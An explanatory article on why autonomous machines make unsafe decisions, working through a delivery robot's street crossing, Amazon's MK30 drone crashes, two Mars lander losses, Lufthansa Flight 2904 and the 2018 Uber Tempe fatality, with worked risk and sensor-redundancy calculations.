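# How autonomous machines make unsafe decisions: incomplete information, unforeseen situations, mismatched terms and operator misreading

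## How an autonomous machine decides, and four ways the decision fails

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. Examples include delivery robots, driverless taxis, many drones, and software agents that send messages or change files for a user. Some accidents happen because a part breaks or a programmer makes a mistake, but an autonomous machine can also choose a dangerous action when every part works as its builders intended. This can happen when the machine lacks a fact it needs, when it meets a situation nobody planned for, when two of its subsystems interpret the same message differently, or when a person misunderstands what it shows or asks and steers it wrong.

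A small delivery robot waiting to cross a street is complicated enough to show all of this.

### The decision cycle

Suppose the street is seven metres wide and has a pedestrian signal. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) uses a robot speed of 5 km/h in its simulations. At that speed, the robot takes five seconds to cross, and a bus travelling at 40 km/h covers about 56 metres in the same time. The robot therefore needs to establish what is on the road out to that distance, and where each thing will be five seconds later, before it leaves the kerb.

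An autonomous machine first senses its surroundings, using cameras to record images and laser scanners and radar to measure distances and speeds. It then classifies what the sensors detected, for example as a bus, a cyclist or a red signal. It tracks each object by linking successive detections, which gives the object's direction and speed, and uses the track to predict its path. The results go into a world model, the machine's internal record of which objects are around it and what each is predicted to do next. A planner compares the available options against that record, the motors carry out the chosen one, and the cycle repeats. If no option looks acceptable, the machine can hand the decision to a person.

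*Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (Radwan, Burgard and Valada, 2018) describes a robot that works roughly like this and reports tests at intersections in Freiburg. One neural network reads the traffic light from a camera image. A second uses the tracks of everything moving nearby to predict where each will go next. The system combines the two outputs to decide whether it is safe to cross. It uses both because crossing on a green light can still be unsafe, for example when an ambulance is coming through on red.

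Stored knowledge fills some of the gaps that the sensors leave. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) lists using this knowledge as a separate function of an autonomous agent, alongside perceiving, building the model, managing goals and planning. It gives the maps in a self-driving car as an example.

### Four faults

*Incomplete information* means that the machine acts without a fact that the right decision depends on. If a van parked twenty metres up the road hides a bus, the bus never enters the world model. This fault usually occurs in sensing, but it can also occur in classification, when the machine labels the bus a billboard, or in prediction, when it misses that the bus is about to turn. Many missing facts are harmless. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, points out that a car approaching a pedestrian crossing must slow down for people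 whatever the colour of their shirts. Rakow also notes that a machine often has to act before it has the relevant facts. For example, a car without information on whether the road ahead is slippery cannot simply stop dead.

An *unforeseen situation* is one for which the designers specified no suitable behaviour. Suppose a road crew has dug up the ramp on the far kerb. The robot's sensors detect the trench, but its planner has only two options, "cross" and "wait", and a robot that crosses will get stuck in the traffic lane. The gap here is in planning, but it can also be in classification, when an object fits none of the machine's categories. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use "open context" for an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. A city street is a fair example. Learning from examples is only a partial solution.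 The robot in *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2017) learned when to cross from sensor data that people had labelled, so its designers didn't have to write rules for every kind of junction, but it had no example of anything absent from the data.

Both of these are internal faults because the error lies in the machine's own decision. An interface fault is an error in what passes between two subsystems, or between the machine and a person.

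An *ontological mismatch* occurs when two subsystems use the same name, number or category for different things, or different ones for the same thing. "Ontology" here means the set of things and categories that a system recognises. Suppose the robot's camera software reports "signal: green" about the light for cars, but the planner uses "signal" for the pedestrian light. The report is true and the planner responds as designed, but the robot rolls out in front of moving traffic. A mismatch can occur between any two stages of the cycle, or between the robot and an outside system that sends it data.

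*Operator misreading* happens at the handover, when a person misunderstands what the machine shows or asks and responds in a way that leads to unsafe behaviour. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle, which still does the driving. The robot sends this helper a picture with the question "Is the way clear?", where "the way" refers to the whole width of the road. The helper looks at the strip of pavement in front of the wheels and answers yes. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a related problem, in which complexity may keep users from understanding how an automated system will respond to their inputs. Sifakis warns that a human supervisor may get a request to take control too late to act on it, or may step in at the wrong moment and override a sound decision.

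### Faults in machines that are not broken

Hardware failures and coding errors have their own methods of handling. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, models the time until a component fails as a probability distribution and handles failures with spare parts and voting among sensors. An implementation error occurs when the hardware or software departs from a correct specification, and the remedy is careful development and checking. Both kinds of fault can be found by comparing what the machine did with what its specification required.

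That comparison may not reveal any of the four faults above. Engineers say a system has a *functional insufficiency* when it works as built but its specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. The safety standard ISO 21448 deals with this problem. One example is a camera that meets its specification but cannot tell a red light from a lit red sign behind it. Another is a planner that has no option for dealing with a missing ramp.

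Real accidents rarely fit a single category. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked hard and up to nine passengers were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship blamed the evening light, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's database of such cases. On that account, the robot did not detect that its light was red, and no part need have been broken. But the company's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, added that a light sensor had not worked properly, according to 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026),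 a Chinese report on the crash. The accident therefore looks like a mixture of functional insufficiency and hardware failure. Starship's explanation also covers only the signal, and does not explain why the robot left the kerb when a bus was approaching.

Starship then routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This narrowed their *operational design domain*, the places and conditions they were designed for. Sifakis includes road types, speed range, weather, time of day and traffic rules in this domain. Limiting a machine to such a domain excludes many dangers, but the machine can leave it undetected, and designers can overlook things inside it.

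An automated vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. For the delivery robot, this might mean stopping on the pavement, out of people's way. Stopping halfway across the road would not qualify, so before starting to cross, the robot has to determine whether it can finish.

### Chance, missing knowledge and missing categories

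A robot can be uncertain about the street in ways that call for different remedies. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) distinguish three of these using the example of a universe that contains only two planets.

An astronomer who has only recorded where two planets tend to be can give the probability of finding one in a certain region, but not its position at a given moment. This randomness, or aleatory uncertainty, depends partly on the choice of model, since Newton's laws would predict the same orbits exactly. If the planets are lumpy but the astronomer's equations treat them as points, the predictions will be slightly wrong. This is missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and better measurements would improve the predictions. A third planet that nobody has put into any model creates what safety engineers call *ontological uncertainty*, a gap in the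 model's categories. More data about the two known planets will not close this gap unless something surprising turns up that makes the astronomer revise the model.

At the kerb, the robot's model treats whether an approaching driver will brake as a matter of chance. The robot also doesn't know whether a bus stands behind the van. That question has only one true answer, as *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) points out about hidden objects generally, and the robot could find it by waiting for a better view. If the robot meets a trench where its map shows a ramp, and it has no category for trenches, its categories are incomplete.

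Gansch and Adee admit that the line between missing knowledge and missing categories is blurred. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether the model is inaccurate or simply wrong. The line between chance and missing knowledge matters less in practice because engineers can express both as probabilities and include them in an estimate of risk, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains. A missing category is harder to handle because no one has listed the event that needs a probability. Gansch and Adee doubt that built-in precautions, such as overlapping sensors, can do much about missing categories, and put more faith in monitoring machines in use and updating them.

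Ontological uncertainty and ontological mismatch are different problems. A robot that has no category for trenches has ontological uncertainty. If two subsystems both have a category called "signal" but apply it to different lights, they have an ontological mismatch.

### Weighing harm against delay

A simple rule captures the choice at the kerb. Let p be the probability that proceeding does harm, H the size of that harm, and D the cost of waiting, with H and D in the same unit. The machine should proceed only if

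p × H < D.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the harm of waiting a minute for the next green light is one unit (D = 1), and the designers judge an injury accident to be as bad as 50,000 such waits (H = 50,000). With a green signal and an empty road, the probability p of an injury accident if the robot goes might be 1 in 100,000. Then p × H is 0.5, which is less than D, so the robot goes. With a red signal and some traffic, p might be 1 in 1,000. Then p × H is 50, so the robot waits. The break-even value of p is D divided by H, or 1 in 50,000.

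People choose H and D, and it is easy to choose them badly. Pinto makes the general point that designers write cost functions to encode human preferences. A designer who considered only the robot's own impact would set H too low. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* reports that a service robot hitting a child dummy at 11.1 km/h carried a 14% risk of serious head injury and a 50% risk of serious chest injury. At 5 km/h the same robot would have about a fifth of the energy. But in Tallinn, the people hurt were bus passengers whom the robot never touched.

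Stopping to wait can also endanger or obstruct other people, and when it does, D has to include those effects. A driverless bus in Gothenburg braked and a tram hit it from behind, without injuries, according to Politis' *Driverless Bus Collides With Tram in Sweden on First Day Carrying Passengers*. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) shows delivery robots that blocked a pavement after rerouting at the same moment.

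Each of the four faults distorts this calculation differently. In the first example, with the van, if the robot counts only what its sensors can detect, p stays at 1 in 100,000 and it goes. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 100 chance of a vehicle coming from behind the van, and a 1 in 5 chance that such a vehicle leads to an accident. Then p is about 1 in 500, p × H is about 100, and the robot should stay where it is. The robot can get this right without detecting the bus if its p allows for the part of the road it cannot observe.

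The trench makes the list of options unreliable, as well as p. The estimate for "cross" assumed five seconds on the road, but a stranded robot might sit there for ten minutes. Waiting is safe but pointless, because the ramp will still be missing at the next green light, and the robot loses another unit every minute. The sensible choice is a detour to another crossing, which might lose three units in all, but the designers left that option out, so the planner can't choose it whatever the value of p.

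Suppose the camera software uses "signal" for the cars' light and the planner uses it for the pedestrian light. When the cars' light turns green, the planner sets p to 1 in 100,000, the value for a green pedestrian light, even though cars are starting to move. If the true value is 1 in 20, p × H is 2,500 rather than the 0.5 the planner computed. Better sensors would not help, because the camera software read the cars' light correctly. The helper's mistaken "yes" can also make the planner's value of p too low. If the machine treats that reply as an order, it no longer considers waiting.

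### Accident reports as evidence

Accident reports are good evidence of how a machine's decision failed. With recorded data and a careful investigator, a report can show which fact was missing, at what stage, and what the machine did next. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a fault can happen. The scheme in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates the detail worth looking for. It distinguishes between failing to notice relevant information, drawing a conclusion from too little of it, and misinterpreting what a user or developer intended.

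Early reports often fall short of that standard. In *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, Wilkins (2026) wrote that the robot had reportedly continued on its delivery route after the Tallinn crash. Starship said that the robot stayed for about ten minutes and that support staff had it moved off the road. *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes collisions in Chicago and Valence to failures of the robots' navigation systems, which barely narrows down which stage of the cycle failed.

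Even an excellent report cannot show how often a fault occurs, because that requires counting both the times it happened and the times it could have. Starship advertises more than ten million deliveries, but a delivery may involve many road crossings or none, and a robot that crosses an empty street on red will probably never appear in the news. Daily Baltic mentions an earlier collision between a delivery robot and a bus in Tallinn, in April 2020, in which nobody was hurt. Without knowing how many times the robots crossed a road, nobody can tell from two known collisions in six years whether they have become safer.

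## Amazon delivery drones, 2024: machines that concluded they had landed

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed in Oregon because their software registered a landing while they were still more than 50 metres up. The drones shut off their propellers, which would have been the right action on the ground. This was a case of incomplete information because the drones had a false value for their height, which can do as much damage as having no value.

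### Two crashes in four minutes

The drones were MK30s, six-propeller aircraft that take off vertically, cruise like aeroplanes and land without a pilot. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, describes the crashes using documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Shortly before 10 a.m., one MK30 dropped its package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut the power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres) over a taxiway.

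The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, gave false readings. Based on these, the software registered the drone as being on the ground, which automatically triggered the shutdown. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

The role of the weather is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an article on a later accident, reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Although the NTSB record classes the weather as fit for visual flight, that doesn't rule out light rain. The probable cause doesn't mention rain or establish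 whether the update contained a coding error, so it is hard to say whether this was a functional insufficiency.

Amazon suspended its commercial drone flights in January 2025, but said the crashes were not the "primary reason". It cited the risk that dust at its Arizona site could, in "extremely rare cases", produce wrong altitude data. On 12 March, the US aviation regulator approved changes to the drones' altitude sensing, and deliveries resumed in April.

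### The missing squat switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that push in when the drone touches the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the drone's software confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but one source suggested the reason was a change in how the drones deliver packages. Amazon had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet.

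Under the MK27's rule, a false lidar reading at 217 feet would have been outvoted two to one because nothing was pushing the prongs in, so squat switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called it "irresponsible" to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessor.

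Amazon is right that nobody has shown what an MK30 with squat switches would have done. It would have run different software, and prongs can fail too. If mud held both prongs in, they would outvote a correctly working lidar. But Amazon's claim to have replicated the switches is hard to reconcile with two crashes in which no other signal stopped the shutdown. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports the company's statement that it has now incorporated "multiple sensor inputs" to prevent such crashes. Amazon declined to tell Bloomberg how they work, so outsiders cannot judge whether one cause could still make them all give false readings.

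### What a second sensor is worth

The value of a backup sensor depends heavily on whether it fails for the same reasons as the main one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor falsely reports a landing on 1 flight in 1,000. The drone has two such sensors and cuts its power only if both report a landing. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, the probability that both are wrong on the same flight is

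1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a dust cloud or a bad update to the software that processes their signals. That cause makes both sensors wrong on 1/10 × 1/1,000 of flights, or 1 in 10,000. The other errors still coincide by chance, but on fewer than one flight in a million, so they hardly change the total. The drone is about a hundred times as likely to shut down in the air as in the first calculation.

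FLYING puts Amazon's 2030 target at 500 million drone deliveries a year. At one flight per delivery, the independent figure would mean 500 false landings a year, and the shared-cause figure would mean about 50,000.

Adding a third sensor vulnerable to the same dust or the same update would leave the figure at about 1 in 10,000. Making the sensors different helps more, because fewer causes then affect them all. A prong and a laser share few causes of error, but a second copy of the same software will repeat the first copy's mistake if it gets the same data. The shared fraction is also the hardest number to obtain. Engineers can measure one sensor's error rate on a test bench, but they may not learn what makes two sensors wrong at once until the machine is in use.

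Failures can also be linked across a fleet. The two MK30s were testing the new software at the same site on the same morning, so their failures were not independent.

### Two landers that shut off their engines above Mars

Contact sensors probably caused the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators inferred the most likely cause from ground tests. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (Casani, 2000) presents the findings of the review board that Casani chaired.

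Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The legs unfolded while the lander was hanging from its parachute, and tests showed this movement produced false touchdown signals. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings, and most of the false ones did. It was supposed to ignore signals from before the final stage of the descent, but it kept them in memory. At 40 metres the software began to act on touchdown signals, and a stored false signal would have made it shut off the engines. By Casani's figures, the lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

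A majority vote among the legs might not have saved the lander, because all three unfolded at the same stage and most of the false signals lasted long enough to register as touchdowns. The case also gives some support to Amazon's caution about squat switches, because a jolt can affect a contact sensor even if rain may not.

Casani said that the software's filter "was not properly implemented", but Thomas Young, who led a separate review, traced the fault to the software's requirements. In testimony published as SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young said that the programmers were not required to clear false signals before using the sensors. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that the false signals were a known feature of the sensors. A system test could have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wrongly wired because of a design error, and the team did not repeat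 the test after correcting the wiring.

The European Space Agency's lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. Its failure is much better documented because it transmitted data on the way down. Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reconstructs the sequence of events in *EXOMARS 2016*.

Schiaparelli carried a unit that measured how fast the lander was turning, and the software added up these measurements to estimate which way it was pointing. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the unit could measure, and the unit raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, but it was swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was nearly upside down.

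The swinging soon died away. About a minute after the parachute opened, a radar came on and began to measure the distance to the ground, apparently without any fault. The radar measured along the lander's own axis, however, so the software had to convert its readings into a height:

height = distance × cos(angle from the vertical).

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so at that angle a distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes a height of about −3.6 kilometres, far below the surface of Mars.

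The software compared the radar with its other navigation data, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had planned only for a faulty radar, not for a wrong orientation. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar height anyway. It released the parachute and fired the thrusters. It was programmed to shut them off when the lander's energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a limit, and the large negative height put the energy below that limit at once. The thrusters stopped after three seconds instead of 30, and the lander switched on the systems meant for use on the ground, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. It was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the surface at roughly 150 metres per second.

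The radar and the turning-rate unit were separate instruments, but the radar height depended on the orientation estimate, so an error in the orientation also made the height wrong. Tolker-Nielsen points out that the radar echoes showed that the lander could not be upside down. The inquiry recommended simple plausibility checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a change from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second. It also found that the project team had believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds and had never measured it. If the flag had been that short, the landing would probably have succeeded. Apart from a sign error that did not affect the outcome, the software did what its specification required, so this was a functional insufficiency.

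### An airliner that was slow to register its landing

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Pilots were flying it, but software controlled when certain braking devices could operate, and that software took nine seconds to detect that the aircraft had landed.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the conditions for deploying the aircraft's ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift, pressing the wheels onto the runway. They would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust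 to slow the aircraft, would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override either rule.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes near the runway, so they flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The crew banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still producing so much lift that the left shock absorber did not compress far enough until nine seconds later, after the aircraft had covered another 755 metres. The spoilers took two more seconds to extend fully, and the reversers took five to reach full power. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The aircraft left the wet runway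 at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and a pilot and a passenger died.

The commission calculated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more to stop, less than half the distance it covered while the software delayed braking. The high touchdown speed had also lengthened the stopping distance by about 40%, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the braking logic as a contributing factor. It asked Airbus to look into an emergency override.

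### Choosing between the two errors

A machine can register a landing that has not happened, as the drones did, or miss a real one, as the A320 did. Rules that make one error rarer often make the other more common. The table extends the invented example by assuming that each sensor also misses a real landing 1 time in 1,000.

| Software registers a landing if | False landing, independent errors | False landing, a tenth of errors shared | Missed landing, independent errors |
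|---|---|---|---|
| its only sensor reports one | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| either of two sensors reports one | 1 in 500 | about 1 in 530 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| both of two sensors report one | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| at least two of three report one | about 1 in 330,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 330,000 |

Requiring two sensors to agree makes false landing detections much rarer but doubles the number of missed landings. The A320's reversers followed this rule, using one shock absorber on each side. A two-of-three vote, as on the MK27, reduces both errors, but most of the benefit is lost when sensors fail for the same reason.

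How much evidence a machine should require before acting as if it has landed depends on the harm that waiting could do. In the rule that compares p × H with D, p is now the probability that the machine is still in the air, H is the harm from shutting down or braking too early, and D is the harm from delaying. A drone that sits on its pad for a few extra seconds with its propellers turning loses very little, so its software can require strong evidence. An airliner at 170 knots uses about 87 metres of runway every second. Reducing lift too early could drop it onto the runway, but waiting becomes more dangerous with each second, and the A320's fixed conditions did not account for how much runway remained.

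Plausibility checks like those proposed after Schiaparelli can reduce false landing detections without much delay. A drone cannot descend from 217 feet to the ground in a fraction of a second, so software could reject a reading that implied it had. The published accounts do not specify whether the MK30s' altitude readings jumped or drifted, so it is unclear whether such a check would have saved them.

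The same kind of condition can prevent a machine from undoing a decision. AIB Denmark's *Final Report A320 (CS-TNV), Copenhagen Denmark, 8 April 2022* (2024) describes an A320 that bounced on landing and deployed its thrust reversers. The captain applied thrust to take off again, but the left wheels were off the ground at that moment. The engine software retracted a reverser only when there was weight on the wheels, so the left reverser stayed open. The crew briefly lost full control, then flew a circuit on one engine and landed. Airbus traced the problem to the bounce combined with a slight delay between the two engines' calculations of whether the aircraft was on the ground, and found that it could affect only A320s and A340s with CFM56 engines.

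## Uber test car, Tempe 2018: a pedestrian whose category kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her. But the software kept changing the category it assigned to her, and each time it stopped using the record of her earlier movement.

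The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes Herzberg as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which relies heavily on Uber's data. Volvo's recorders confirmed the car's speed and movements, but the record of how the software classified Herzberg comes from Uber alone. That record covers a system still under development in 2018, so it can't show how well the driverless taxis of 2026 recognise pedestrians.

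### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). Herzberg was walking from left to right and had to cross the neighbouring lane, called the left lane in the table, before she reached the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path | Distance to point of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none | 107 m |
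| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | stationary | 100 m |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | 80 m |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane | 74 m |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | 72 to 51 m |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | 49 m |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | 47 m |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 28 m |
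| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | 22 m |

The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others follow approximately from the car's recorded speeds.

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths put Herzberg in front of the car. By then she was already partly in its lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. That might have worked for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible. The software registered an emergency only at that point. It withheld braking for a second, then sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had begun to slow earlier, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

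### Three rules for predicting movement

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the places where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal that depended on its category. For example, the software generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the main report, describes three rules that made this method fail.

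When an object's category changed, the software stopped using its tracking history, so Herzberg's history restarted every time her category switched between "vehicle" and "other". Immediately after most of these changes, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. If her category stayed the same for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, at right angles to her actual path.

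The software assigned no goal to an object in the category "other" and treated its current position as fixed. It counted the object as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path. This is sensible for a rubbish bin, but the software used "other" for everything it could not identify. It had no measurement of such an object's speed and in effect assumed the speed was zero.

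The software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's observed speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, so the crosswalk rule never applied to her directly. The NTSB still links the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk, and adds that the design did not consider jaywalkers. It doesn't explain how the lack of a crosswalk could have affected how the software classified her, as well as how it predicted her path.

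Keeping the tracking history would probably have been enough to reveal the danger. Based on the lane widths in the NTSB report, Herzberg was about 3 metres short of the left lane when the radar detected her, and she entered it about 1.7 seconds later, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. The left lane and the car's lane were each 4.1 metres wide. At 3.9 seconds before impact, a program that extended her path in a straight line, without classifying her, would have predicted that she would be in the car's lane from about 2.3 to 4.6 seconds later. At its current speed, the car would reach her path in 3.7 seconds, while she was still in its lane.

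### What "bicycle" meant to each part of the software

"Bicycle" was an understandable label for a person pushing a bicycle, and the classification software used it to describe what the sensors had detected. The prediction software, however, took the label to mean something that travels along a lane, and a person wheeling a bicycle across a road does not move that way. This comes close to an ontological mismatch, although it occurred inside one company's software.

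The situation was also unforeseen, in that the designers had specified no suitable behaviour for it. Other people at Uber had foreseen it. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Where Herzberg crossed, the strip between the carriageways had brick paving that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling people not to cross.

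Ladkin (2019) argued in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* that a decent process for identifying hazards would have caught both the inappropriate categories and the lost history. The software had a category for pedestrians but assigned them no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Ladkin, a safety engineer working from a press article published before the NTSB's report, understood that it had no category for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but the argument holds either way. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg pointed out that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between junctions, so a list of hazards that left out jaywalking would have omitted the most common kind of pedestrian death.

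The changing labels were also a sign that the software did not know what it was tracking. Green complains in *Death By Uber 4* that the software failed to alert Vasquez about five seconds before impact, when it could not identify the object ahead. An alert for every unidentified object might sound so often that operators would ignore it. Slowing slightly for an unidentified object that had already moved towards the car's lane would have been less disruptive. In the rule that compares p × H with D, D would have been a second or two of delay, which even a small probability of hitting someone would outweigh.

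### A second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The second figure limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration or deceleration changes, to prevent abrupt braking.

When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a period Uber called *action suppression*, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator that the period had begun. If the danger remained after that second, the software calculated whether braking within its two limits could prevent the collision. If it could, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually, as it would not brake hard merely to make a collision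 less severe.

Under these rules, the software could in practice brake hard after a suppression period only if the danger had eased in the meantime. An emergency by definition called for more braking than the limits allowed, and after a second at 45 mph the car would be 20 metres closer to the obstacle. If the obstacle was real and stayed in the way, the car would then need to brake even harder to avoid it.

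Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Ladkin considers this concern partly justified, because a car that brakes hard where a human driver wouldn't is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's record also gives it some plausibility, since another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 collisions followed unnecessary braking.

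Fear of false alarms explains only part of the design. An unnecessary beep cannot cause a rear-end collision, so the software could have alerted Vasquez as soon as it began to withhold braking. That alone would have helped little, since she would have had only 1.2 seconds to react. It is harder to defend ruling out emergency braking after the one-second delay, when the software had had time to rule out a false alarm and the hazard was still there. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action might be reasonable in a developmental system, but found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

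### Whether the car could have stopped

At 44.8 mph the car was covering 20.0 metres per second. If it could have braked at a constant 7 m/s² from the first instant, its stopping distance would have been

v² / 2a = 20.0² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres.

The jerk limit makes the distance longer. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In that time the car travels

20.0 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.7 metres

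and slows to 15.1 metres per second. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes another 16.3 metres, which makes 42 metres in all.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car had 74 metres left and could have stopped within its own braking limits with about 32 metres to spare. At 2.6 seconds, when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, it had about 49 metres and could still have stopped with 7 metres to spare. At 1.2 seconds, when the software registered an emergency, it had about 22 metres, and the last chance to stop within the limits had passed about a second earlier. The car was slightly slower by then, but it still needed about 40 metres with the gradual build-up of braking, or 27 metres at a constant 7 m/s².

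Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have helped. The Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g at the site, or about 9 m/s², well above the software's limit. The next table gives rough estimates of the car's speed after 22 metres if it had started braking at that moment.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed after 22 metres |
|---|---|
| what actually happened | 39 mph |
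| building at 5 m/s³ towards 7 m/s² | 35 mph |
| building at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | stopped, with about a metre to spare |

Real brakes do not reach full force instantly, so the last two rows are too favourable. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car in the last row would have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph. The table also shows that, in the final second, the jerk limit mattered more than the limit on braking force. Within the original limits, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed by only 4 mph. At 24 mph, the car would have had less than two-fifths of the kinetic energy it had at 39 mph.

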